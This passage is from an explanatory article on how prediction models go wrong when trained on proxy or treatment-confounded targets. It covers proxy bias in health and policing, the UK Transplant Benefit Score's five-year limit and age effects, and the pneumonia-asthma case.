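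To see why, let X be the features already in the model and Z the one under consideration. The simple model predicts E[Y | X] and the complex one predicts E[Y | X, Z]. Call these scores R₁ and R₂, and let D = R₂ − R₁ be the change that Z makes to a person's score. Then

E[(R₂ − Y*)²] − E[(R₁ − Y*)²] = E[D²] − 2E[D·Y*]

The left side is the extra squared error against the true outcome from adding Z. The right side comes from writing R₂ as R₁ + D and expanding the squares. The term 2E[D·R₁] in the expansion is zero because D averages zero among people with the same X.

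E[D²] can't be negative, so changing the scores reduces the error only if D is sufficiently aligned with Y*. If D tends to be positive where the true outcome is low, the second term adds to the error instead of reducing it. When the score is linear in Z, the direction of D depends on Z's correlation with the proxy, given X. If Z's correlation with the true outcome, given X, has the opposite sign, the complex model must do worse. It must also do worse if Z's correlation with the true outcome is zero, provided Z changes the scores at all.

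A feature does harm if its covariances with the construct and the proxy have opposite signs, but it can also do harm when both are positive. In the linear case, this happens when its covariance with the construct is less than half its covariance with the proxy.

In the cost example, suppose patients have a need of 10 and half of them are in each group. A model without group as an input predicts 8.5 for everyone, so its squared error as a measure of need is 1.5² = 2.25. A model with group as an input predicts 10 for A and 7 for B, with squared errors of 0 and 9, or 4.5 on average. Adding the group moves every score by 1.5, in directions unrelated to need, so E[D²] is 2.25 and E[D·Y*] is zero. The error rises by 4.5 − 2.25 = 2.25, which matches the formula.

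The result depends on the error having a pattern. In the supplement to their paper, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the proxy is just the true outcome plus independent noise, adding a feature never makes the ideal model worse, so the usual advice is right in that case.

#### Arrests and crime

American judges see risk scores when deciding whether to detain someone before trial. The judge wants to know whether the person will commit a crime, but the models predict arrests. Two people may have the same number of past arrests although only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little to do with behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. For the same reason, that person is more likely to be arrested again, so adding neighbourhood to the model raises the score of the person who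 is less likely to offend.

Past arrests are a collider, which is a variable with two separate causes. Among people with the same value of a collider, more of one cause usually means less of the other, even if the causes are unrelated in the population. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues build a simple linear model with every variable scaled to a variance of 1. They set the effect of neighbourhood on arrests, the effect of behaviour on arrests and the persistence of behaviour all to 0.4. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, their formulas show that, among people with the same past arrests, neighbourhood has a covariance of about 0.31 with future arrests and −0.064 with future behaviour. The signs are opposite, so the predictive model should leave neighbourhood out.

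They then turn to real records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model uses age and the number of past arrests, and the complex one adds whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Both predict real rearrests. But nobody has a record of all the crimes these people later committed, so the researchers simulate future offending with the formula

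logit P(offence) = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

Here Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the assumed link between district and offending among people of the same age with the same past arrests. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues try values of ρ from about −2 to 2. The simple model has the higher AUC for simulated crime when ρ is negative, and the complex model does when ρ is positive and large enough.

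This shows how much depends on ρ, but it isn't evidence about ρ's value. Someone who believes that heavily policed districts have more crime even among people with the same arrest record can accept the theorem and still include the district in the model.

#### High-need patients

The health care test is stronger because it includes a measure of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the public version of the care-management data, a synthetic dataset that protects patients' privacy by approximating the statistical patterns of the original. They trained two models to predict future cost. The complex model used 150 predictors, covering current health, past spending and demographics such as age, sex and race. The simple model used only the 128 that described current health.

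The researchers then counted how many of the highest-scoring patients had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. At every programme size they tried, up to about 20,000 places, the simple model selected more patients with three or more conditions and more Black patients. A developer who compared the models only on cost prediction would have had no reason to discard the 22 extra predictors.

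In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) explain the result by saying that, once a model includes a patient's current health, past spending and demographics reflect access to care more than medical need. This is plausible for past spending but less obvious for age, which one would expect to predict future illness. The comparison also drops all 22 predictors together, so it cannot show which of them caused the harm.

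### Which proxies mislead

Whether a feature or a proxy is safe depends on how the record is produced. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) describes this with causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second.

Many proxies in health care are affected by the construct they stand for. Illness leads to spending, for example, and disease leads to a diagnosis. Mhasawade and colleagues call such a proxy unbiased if, among people with the same value of Y*, it does not depend on their group. It is biased if group membership is linked to the proxy other than through Y*, either directly or through a common cause. Cost in the worked example is biased because, at a need of 10, it is 10 in one group and 7 in the other.

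A proxy can also be upstream of the construct, meaning that the recorded variable affects the construct. For example, blood pressure this year might stand in for heart damage ten years from now. This proxy is biased if, among people with the same blood pressure, one group goes on to have more damage on average than another, perhaps because its members get worse treatment in between.

These distinctions determine what a developer can learn about Y* without observing it. The test is the equality form of calibration by group, which requires people with the same score to have the same average outcome in every group. Suppose a developer can run this test only on the proxy.

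| Proxy | If the score passes on the proxy | If the score fails on the proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downstream, unbiased | It passes on the construct only under further assumptions | It fails on the construct |
| Downstream, biased | It fails on the construct, under further assumptions | No conclusion |
| Upstream, unbiased | It passes on the construct | It fails on the construct only under further assumptions |
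| Upstream, biased | It fails on the construct, under further assumptions | No conclusion |

The further assumptions mainly rule out coincidences, such as two effects that exactly cancel, and proxies so noisy that they hide a real difference. Mhasawade and colleagues leave the exact form of these assumptions to later work. Even so, the second row of the table implies that when a proxy is biased, as cost is, passing the fairness test is a reason to expect the model to be unfair on the outcome that matters.

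Their simulations match the table. In one, they simulated 10,000 people with a true outcome and three downstream proxies, one of them biased, and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the biased proxy passed the test on that proxy but failed it on the true outcome and on both unbiased proxies. The failure looked smaller on the noisier of the unbiased proxies, so an unbiased but noisy record can reveal a problem but understate its size.

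Mhasawade and colleagues also reanalysed the synthetic care-management data, treating cost as the biased proxy and the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased one. Among patients with the same score from a cost model without race, White patients had somewhat higher costs than Black patients. In the original study, the small difference ran the other way. A developer who assumed cost was unbiased might try to close this gap by adding race to the model. When the researchers did so, the gap in cost closed at the 55th percentile, the cutoff they examined, but the gap in chronic conditions widened.

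The theorem about features explains why. Among patients with the same score, being Black was associated with lower cost but more illness. Adding race to the model therefore lowered Black patients' scores, because the health system spends less on them.

### Diagnosed diabetes

The reanalysis assumes that recorded chronic conditions are an unbiased proxy for health. This is doubtful because a condition counts only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Diabetes data can show how much this matters. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used a US national health survey that asks people whether a doctor has ever told them they have diabetes and offers them all a blood test, which can find cases no doctor has noticed.

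The sample consists of 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70 who were surveyed from 2011 to 2018. The model is meant to decide whom to screen for diabetes, and earlier research suggests that screening is typically worthwhile for people with a risk above 1.5%. A model trained only on doctors' diagnoses, with age, body mass index and race or ethnicity as inputs, underestimated the risk in every group, and did so more for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients than for White patients. A hospital that used these risk estimates would screen too few people, and those it wrongly passed over would disproportionately be from minority groups.

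Diagnosis is an especially awkward target for a screening model because a model trained on past diagnoses partly predicts whom doctors have already found, while screening is meant to find the people they missed.

The result changes when the target counts a person as diabetic if either the blood test or a diagnosis indicates diabetes. Without race, a model trained on this target gives misleading scores. At an estimated risk of 1%, about 1.6% of Asian patients and 0.5% of White patients have diabetes. Adding race largely corrects this. So adding race improves the scores when the target is close to the disease, but it widened the health gap in the care-management data because the target was cost. Whether to include race is also a legal and ethical question, but even the statistical question can't be answered without examining the target.

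Wiens and colleagues (2022) describe a related problem with medical tests, which they call "disparate censorship". Developers often label untested patients as healthy, although doctors test some groups more than others. Suppose that 10% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test a random 80% of one group and 50% of the other with a perfect test. The records will then show disease rates of 8% and 5%. A model that can distinguish the groups will learn this difference as if it were a difference in actual disease rates.

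### What the records cannot supply

All of these methods require knowing how the proxy relates to the construct, and the records used to train the model do not contain that information. In the cost example, cost data cannot distinguish a patient in group B who has a need of 7 and receives full care from one who has a need of 10 and receives 70% of the care they need, because both cost 7.

If the hospital knew the factor was 0.7, it could divide group B's predicted costs by 0.7 and admit both groups at a need of 7. But if it guessed 0.5, it would admit group B at a need of 5 and group A at 7, reversing the disparity.

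Zanger-Tishler and colleagues face the same difficulty with features. A developer can use the records to calculate a feature's correlation with the proxy, but usually has to rely on theory or a guess for its correlation with the true outcome. Mhasawade and colleagues need to know the setting well enough to draw the right graph, and they need at least one proxy they can trust to be unbiased. They say it is unclear whether anyone can identify a biased proxy without an unbiased one.

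Mikhaeil and colleagues handle the missing knowledge by building an explicit assumption into the model. In their diabetes example, they treat disease severity as unobserved and assume that people without health insurance must be sicker before they get a diagnosis. They use public health research on how often diabetes goes undiagnosed, and their adjusted predictions are more accurate and more equitable than those of a model trained on diagnoses alone. They present this as a demonstration rather than a case study. Where such research does not exist, they recommend varying the assumption to see how much the predictions change. A hospital can at least learn from this that it does not know enough to rely on the proxy.

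Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group of people. The group may be large enough to choose between sets of features even if it is too small to train a model. The diabetes survey could measure the outcome for thousands of people because a blood test is a fairly direct measure of the disease. For something as broad as a patient's need for extra help, a hospital may first have to decide what to measure.

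## A five-year limit in the score that allocates donor livers

Hospitals record deaths far more reliably than illness or need, so a model that predicts survival avoids most of the errors of using cost or diagnosis as the target. But it takes decades to see how long people live after treatment, so developers have to choose a cutoff. The algorithm that ranks British patients for donor livers counts only the first five years, which leaves out most of what a young patient could gain from a transplant.

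In another respect, this algorithm, the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), is closer to its goal than the care-management score was. It predicts how long a patient would live with a particular liver and subtracts how long the same patient would live without a transplant, rather than assuming that the sickest patients benefit most. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ allocation in the UK, introduced the score in March 2018 as part of the National Liver Offering Scheme. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the scheme as the first they know of to offer organs based on a statistical prediction of benefit.

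### How a liver reaches a patient

Before 2018, most livers went to a transplant centre in the donor's region, where doctors gave priority to the patients with the most severe disease, as measured by UKELD, a score based on a few blood tests. The new scheme ranks patients nationally for livers from donors whose death was confirmed by brain-stem tests. If death was confirmed after the donor's heart stopped, the liver still goes to a regional centre, which chooses the patient.

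NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the order in which patients are offered livers. An adult donor's liver goes first to "super-urgent" patients and then to several small groups, including children with hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer, and people who also need a new heart, lung or intestine. If surgeons can split the liver, staff offer part of it to children and small adults.

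For the remaining adults, a computer program picks one of two lists at random. It has a 90% chance of picking the main list, of people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. Otherwise it picks a list of people with "variant syndromes", such as severe itching, for whom UKELD is often a poor guide to need. The program ranks the variant list by waiting time and the main list by TBS.

On the main list, the program first removes anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg. It then calculates a TBS for each remaining patient and ranks them from highest to lowest, within the rules on blood groups. Staff offer the liver to the first patient by name, and that patient's transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond. If the centre declines, staff offer the liver to the next patient.

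The score uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, type of liver disease, several blood tests and, for people with cancer, the number and size of their tumours. It also uses six facts about the donor, including age, cause of death and diabetes. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* gives the numbers for the original version, which were 21 and seven. NHSBT later kept only the statistically significant factors.

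A high score does not guarantee a liver, and some patients without a high score receive one. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) counts 6,623 transplants since the scheme began. In 2,389 of them, a named patient on the main list accepted the liver, so the TBS directly determined a little over a third of transplants. The rest went through the urgent groups, the variant list, the regional centres and other routes.

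### What happens after year five

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, defines the score as the difference between two estimates of five-year survival. The published scores are in days, and they correspond to the average time a patient would live within those five years. If T₁ is survival with the liver and T₀ is survival without a transplant, then

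TBS = E[min(T₁, 5 years) | X, D] − E[min(T₀, 5 years) | X]

X stands for the patient's features and D for the donor's. The min means that anyone who lives longer than five years counts as living exactly five. A patient predicted to live 1,600 days after a transplant and 300 days without one scores 1,300. Nobody can score more than 1,826, the number of days in five years.

Suppose that two patients are waiting for the same liver and that the model predicts both of their futures perfectly.

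| | 30-year-old | 65-year-old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life without a transplant | 4 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 40 | 15 |
| Full gain | 36 | 14 |
| Gain within five years | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The 30-year-old would gain 22 more years than the 65-year-old, but the 65-year-old gets the liver because the limit removes 35 years from the younger patient's gain and only 10 from the older patient's.

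A somewhat longer limit would not help the 30-year-old. With a ten-year limit, the 30-year-old would gain 6 years and the 65-year-old 9, so the 65-year-old would still come first. The two would tie at a limit of 18 years, with a gain of 14 years each, and the 30-year-old would come first only if the limit were longer than that.

If every patient would live past the limit with a transplant, the first term of the formula is five years for all of them. The score is then 5 − T₀, so ranking by benefit is the same as ranking by who would die soonest without a transplant. Real patients come fairly close to this. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, note that about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, and that predicted survival with one is about 4.5 years for most groups. They conclude that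 the algorithm mostly measures need, although NHSBT replaced the old system mainly to take survival after the transplant into account.

The example exaggerates how much younger patients gain on average. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who had transplants with people who did not, over a much longer period than five years. The gain was 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 at 30 to 49, 6.3 at 50 to 69 and 3.7 at 70 and over. Its method, restricted mean survival time, also stops counting at a fixed point, so these figures probably understate what the youngest patients gain. But they give little reason to think that a longer limit would reverse the ranking.

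### Why NHSBT chose five years

The developers chose a five-year limit because data for that length of follow-up "were readily available" and data for longer periods were not, as they explain in a passage that Narayanan and colleagues quote. The original models used data on people who joined the waiting list or had a transplant between 2006 and 2012. NHSBT took the records from its registry in mid-2014, so they could cover about eight years for the earliest patients but only 18 months for the latest.

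In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected to NHSBT that a five-year cap "diminishes the benefits for younger patients" because it ignores the years of life they would gain beyond the fifth. The group added that young adults would have to compete directly with all other adults, and that a long wait would damage their prospects of a career and a family. Narayanan and colleagues could not tell why the developers kept the cap, but suggest that the developers may not have realised how much it would affect younger patients.

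The shortage of data is now a weaker reason for the limit. When NHSBT updated its models, it used transplants from 2006 to 2016 and registry records from April 2021, so it could have followed the earliest recipients for up to 15 years, but it kept the five-year limit. In April 2025, seven patient organisations asked it to give more weight to the years beyond five, now that longer follow-up data existed. Another 103 patients and members of the public signed their joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), in a week.

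But more follow-up after transplants would improve only half of the calculation. Most people have a transplant, die or otherwise leave the waiting list within two years. NHS Blood and Transplant had so little data past that point, especially for cancer patients, that it replaced the observed survival curve in the updated models with one estimated from other registries and clinical knowledge. A longer limit would rely more heavily on such estimates. The problem is smaller for patients who would die within a year or two without a transplant, because the limit doesn't affect their T₀.

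### Scores by age

The age problem became widely known in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver. As Narayanan and colleagues recount, Meredith discovered by accident that the score existed. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She eventually found an online TBS calculator built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, and used it to see how strongly age affected the score. Doctors could not override the score, and patients had no way to appeal.

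Harrison also co-wrote the most detailed study of the problem, *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia and colleagues, 2024). The study started with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom Edinburgh's transplant unit had assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and a UKELD of at least 49, the minimum for the UK waiting list. The researchers calculated each patient's TBS from their age and blood results, using representative synthetic data for the remaining inputs, and compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 and over.

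| Median | Ages 25 to 49 | Ages 60 and over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by UKELD and by two versions of MELD, the severity score used in the United States and several European countries. But the older group's median TBS was almost twice the younger group's. Some older patients had a TBS high enough to make an offer likely even with a UKELD below 49, which is too low to qualify for the waiting list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 for an offer to be likely.

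Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that it was "impossible" for anyone under 45 to score high enough for priority. The Edinburgh figures suggest that this is slightly overstated, since the two groups' scores overlap, though only a little. Three quarters of the younger patients scored below about 1,100, and three quarters of the older patients scored above it.

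Nearly all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant, where the medians differ by 598 days, compared with only 26 days for predicted survival with one. The limit by itself therefore does not put older patients first. If the 30-year-old in the earlier example would also live only one year without a transplant, both patients would gain four years within the limit and tie, although their full gains would be 39 and 14 years. Because the score does not count the younger patient's extra decades, predicted survival without a transplant decides the order.

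Narayanan and colleagues accept the prediction that younger patients would survive longer on the list. Attia and colleagues are more doubtful, and suggest that biases in the waiting-list data and the short follow-up may have made the predictions of benefit less accurate. A more than threefold difference between patients with the same UKELD looks large. If it is too large, better modelling would narrow the gap in scores even with the limit in place.

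Attia and colleagues calculated scores for one unit's patients and did not follow real offers, so their study does not show how much longer younger people wait. The published waiting figures cover all patients but give less information about age. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, between 59% and 74% of adults who joined the non-urgent list during the scheme had a transplant within a year, depending on the year they joined. The figure was 61% for those who joined in 2023/24.

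In the monitoring report, the age mix of people receiving livers from brain-dead donors differed significantly between the periods before and after the scheme began (p = 0.00066), while the median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56. This fits the view of Attia and colleagues that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients, but the test does not show the direction of the change, and the period includes the pandemic.

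The patient organisations' statement includes accounts of very long waits. One person, aged 39 at transplant, waited more than three years and became too ill to work or do anything but "nap on the sofa". Another, aged 27, had planned suicide after a couple of years on the list. These accounts show how a long wait can harm someone who is in no immediate danger of dying, and a score based on survival cannot measure that harm. They are weaker evidence about the five-year limit, since one of the patients waited two years on the variant list, where the TBS plays no part.

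### When cancer appeared to prolong life

The scheme also had a prediction error unrelated to the five-year limit. The model of waiting-list survival predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Because the score subtracts predicted survival without a transplant, cancer patients' scores were too low. For the first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, the TBS rarely allocated them livers.

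The developers had fitted separate models for people with and without cancer. The cancer model relied on only 660 people, compared with 3,859 for the other. Cancer patients on the list also tended to have healthier livers. Their median bilirubin, which rises as the liver fails, was 21, compared with 57 for everyone else, and 96% of them were living at home rather than in hospital, compared with 83%. These differences explain why cancer patients as a group might survive longer, but the model was supposed to allow for them. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the cancer patients were younger or healthier in other ways too. (They were not younger. Their median age was 58, compared with 53.)

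Each model's coefficients looked reasonable on their own, so the error became obvious only when researchers switched a simulated patient from one disease group to the other.

Another weakness was how the original models handled the year a patient joined the list. They included it as a factor because survival had changed over time, but treated everyone who joined after 2012 as having joined in the earliest year of the data, 2006 or 2009. NHS Blood and Transplant found that the predicted survival curve changed a great deal depending on which year it used.

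NHSBT's monitoring committee had noticed that cancer patients were receiving few offers, and in November 2019 NHSBT's liver advisers agreed to set up a group to update the models. The group compared 14 simulated versions of the scheme, using the people on the list in the scheme's first full financial year. The revision, which took effect on 4 October 2022, used more recent patients, combined years into periods and assigned new patients to the latest one. It more than doubled the number of patients used to build the cancer model, to 1,387. In May 2023, NHSBT also stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. Two years later, the patient organisations were still asking whether the change had helped cancer patients as intended.

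This revision could not have solved the problem in the two-patient example, where every prediction is already perfect. A longer limit would not have corrected the cancer model either. An accuracy test that compares predicted with actual survival over five years can reveal the cancer model's error, at least in principle, but it cannot measure survival beyond five years.

### The case for the scheme

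Critics and defenders agree that deaths on the waiting list fell after 2018. Allen and colleagues report a significant fall in the first two years (p < 0.0001), and survival after transplantation did not worsen. Survival measured from the day people joined the list also improved (p = 0.005). Attia and colleagues acknowledge that short-term deaths on the list fell and that mortality became more even across ages. This suggests that older patients had previously been more likely to die while waiting, and that some of the shift in allocation towards them corrected an existing disadvantage.

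In 2023, The Lancet published two replies to the earlier criticism of the cancer model. A reader's comment under the article by Narayanan and colleagues summarises them. Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do not do well after an early transplant because the cancer tends to return. Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD, which critics had proposed as an alternative, has its own problems with cancer patients. The first reply is a good reason not to rush every cancer patient to a transplant, but it is still implausible that adding cancer to an otherwise identical patient prolongs life.

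The commenter also objects that the old rule was a statistical formula too, and that any scarce resource needs some rule. This is fair. Narayanan and colleagues usually oppose decisions based on predictions about individuals, but they accept that livers must be allocated in some principled way and that the developers took great care.

The score's share of the improvement is harder to determine because the scheme moved from regional lists to a national one on the same day. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list allowed the scheme to reach very sick patients in regions that had been short of livers. They also think the TBS may be a better measure of need than UKELD.

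The later monitoring figures are less impressive than those for the first two years. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since it began, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Within two years of joining, the share was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since. The pandemic accounts for some of this variation, but the ranges overlap enough that the early gains may not have fully lasted. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

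Whether the limit is a mistake depends partly on the goal. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page says that the organisation expected both more years of life from each donated liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list. A score that mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die is quite good at reducing deaths on the list but poor at gaining years of life, as the 30-year-old's lost 36 years illustrate.

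*The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes the simulation that led to the scheme, in which researchers compared allocation by need, by expected survival after a transplant and by the difference between the two. Allocation by the difference reduced deaths on the list and produced the most years of life. These results appeared to favour the scheme, but a simulation can count only the years its models predict. If the survival estimates stop at five years, the total for the whole population leaves out any years after that, just as the score does.

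One could also defend a limit on ethical grounds. Without one, a 65-year-old who would die within a year might lose every liver to 30-year-olds who could wait, and many people would find that unfair. But someone who wanted to protect older patients for this reason would have to decide how much protection to give them. With the five-year limit, that amount depended on how much follow-up data the registry happened to contain.

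### The 2025 review

NHSBT began asking patients for their views on the scheme in early 2025. The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited transplant recipients and people waiting for a transplant to complete a survey that would help NHSBT decide whether to keep the scheme unchanged. The seven patient organisations asked for a published, peer-reviewed account of the calculation, a review of how it weighs age, and some allowance for patients' quality of life while they wait.

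NHSBT presented draft recommendations at two webinars on 23 September. PSC Support, the charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), responded six days later in its *NLOS* statement. PSC is a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in young adults. According to the statement, the review recommended a simpler score based on need, which would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. Under the review's recommendations, the new scheme should not use age as an "unadjusted variable". It should bring cancer and variant syndromes into the same system, with extra points for certain diagnoses, and let patients calculate their own scores and appeal.

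These proposals would help younger patients by no longer using the score to measure benefit, whereas the patient group had suggested in 2015 that NHSBT count more of the years after a transplant. Under a pure need score without age, the 30-year-old and the 65-year-old would tie if their blood results and symptoms were the same. This would remove the penalty for being young, but the score still wouldn't include the longer life that a younger patient might gain. PSC Support welcomed the change, though only if the need score includes more than the risk of death.

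The charity was more worried about the timing, saying that NHSBT had gone over five years without making adjustments it had already agreed to. It asked NHSBT to let regional centres keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because doctors had used these livers to help PSC patients who were passed over in the national ranking.

The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still used the TBS. In November, NHSBT's statisticians were examining what effects the recommendations would have. At the end of the year, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Mumford heads NHSBT's transplant statistics. Rowe is a liver specialist who co-wrote the 2024 study of age and served on the group that updated the models.

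## Predicting outcomes that past treatment has already changed

The Transplant Benefit Score includes a separate estimate of what would happen to each patient without a transplant. Many risk models have no such estimate and learn from records that mix treated and untreated patients. A hospital that uses one of these models to decide whom to treat can choose the wrong patients, even when the target is as clearly defined as death and the records contain no errors.

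A model trained this way estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under past decisions. The hospital needs the untreated risk, E[Y(0) | X]. Since Y equals Y(1) for people who received treatment and Y(0) for everyone else, the two differ by

E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y | X] = P(T = 1 | X) × E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X, T = 1]

The first factor on the right is the share of similar patients who received treatment, and the second is how much it helped them. The model therefore underestimates risk most for patients doctors treat most often and most successfully.

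Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 pneumonia patients with asthma all go to intensive care and 5 of them die. Without intensive care, 20 would have died. Another 100 pneumonia patients receive ordinary care, and 10 of them die. A perfectly calibrated model gives the asthma patients a risk of 5% and the others 10%, although the asthma patients' risk without intensive care is 20%. If the hospital used these scores to move lower-risk patients out of intensive care, 20 asthma patients would die instead of 5.

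The 5% figure describes asthma patients at hospitals that send them to intensive care, so it would be wrong for a hospital that doesn't. This matters because, as Liu and colleagues point out, many public bodies lack the data or staff to train their own models and have to use ones developed elsewhere.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The example simplifies a real case. In the mid-1990s, a project in Pittsburgh tried to lower the cost of care by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe this aim in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support*. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight models for this purpose, using the records of 14,199 patients at 78 American hospitals. They tested the models on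 4,352 of these patients, 11% of whom had died. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. By that measure, all eight models looked useful for deciding whom to treat at home.

The 1997 paper lists asthma among its 46 variables but does not report what the models learned about it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's methods, which produced readable if-then rules, generated a rule linking a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

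The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight, had an AUC of 0.77. The team decided the neural networks were too risky to use on patients. It knew several ways to correct them for asthma, but it could not inspect them for similar patterns that nobody had thought of. Pregnant women, for example, might also have a low recorded risk because doctors treat them aggressively. Logistic regression had learned the same asthma pattern, but the team could see asthma's weight and change it.

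Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same 14,199 patients. It had the highest AUC of the five methods they compared (0.857), and it too associated asthma with a lower risk of death. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, patterns the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and they recommend investigating before anyone edits the model.

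Editing the model only partly fixes the problem. In the invented example, if the asthma term were deleted, the model would predict the same 10% risk for asthma patients as for everyone else, which is still half their untreated risk. A doctor could choose a positive weight instead, but would need information from outside the data to decide how large it should be.

The intensive care explanation is probably right, though it began as the doctors' educated guess. Caruana's 2017 account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that when the team asked the doctors about the rule, they thought asthma patients had probably gone directly to a ward or intensive care. They also thought that people with asthma notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. If so, part of these patients' lower risk came from arriving early and might remain without intensive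 care.

All 14,199 patients were in hospital, so the records contained no evidence of how they would have done at home. Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low one at home. Asthma is a good reason to doubt this. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would avoid the assumption, but the researchers considered such a trial unethical because some severely ill patients would be sent home.

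*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used better data, from 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. It also widened the target from death to "dire outcomes", which included severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. This target is closer to untreated risk because it counts patients who survived respiratory failure thanks to intensive care. It still doesn't count asthma patients whom doctors sent to intensive care as a precaution. The models were also trained on home and hospital patients together, so they still estimated risk under the doctors' past decisions.

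### Two ways to estimate untreated risk

If the records include enough untreated people, analysts can correct the estimate in two standard ways. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, derive both from the same assumptions:

- A person's recorded outcome is the one that follows from the treatment they received, and does not depend on how anyone else was treated.
- Among people with the same X, whether someone received treatment is unrelated to Y(0). In other words, X includes every cause that treatment and the untreated outcome share.
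- Some people with every combination of features went untreated, so P(T = 0 | X) is above zero wherever the hospital needs a prediction.

One correction is to fit the model only on untreated cases:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first step holds because untreated and treated people with the same X have the same average Y(0). The second holds because the recorded outcome for untreated people is Y(0).

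The other correction gives each untreated person a weight w = 1/P(T = 0 | X) and each treated person a weight of zero. Then

E[wY | X] = E[wY(0) | X] = E[w | X] × E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X]

Only untreated people have nonzero weight, and their outcome Y is Y(0), so Y(0) can replace Y. Treatment is unrelated to Y(0) once X is fixed, so the average splits into the average weight times the average of Y(0). The average weight is P(T = 0 | X) × 1/P(T = 0 | X), which is 1.

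Neither method works in the earlier example, because every asthma patient went to intensive care. Suppose instead that 900 of 1,000 asthma patients go to intensive care and 45 of them die, while 20 of the 100 who do not go die. A model trained on all 1,000 patients estimates a risk of 65/1,000, or 6.5%. A model trained only on the untreated patients estimates 20/100, or 20%. Weighting counts each untreated patient ten times, which gives 200 deaths in 1,000, or 20% again.

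The two methods always agree for a single group like this one, but they can differ when a simple model fits many groups at once. Fitting on untreated cases alone tunes the model to the kinds of patients who usually go without treatment. Weighting makes the untreated cases resemble the whole population, but it relies heavily on a few people. Here the estimate for 1,000 patients depends on 100 of them and has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

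### Where the assumptions fail in hospital records

Doctors often act on information that the records omit. Suppose they keep those 100 asthma patients out of intensive care because the patients look well, and only 8 die. Both corrections now give asthma patients a risk of 8%, below the 10% for other patients, so asthma again appears protective, even if 192 of the other 900 asthma patients would have died without intensive care. The corrections can also overestimate risk if doctors withhold intensive care from patients who are too frail to benefit.

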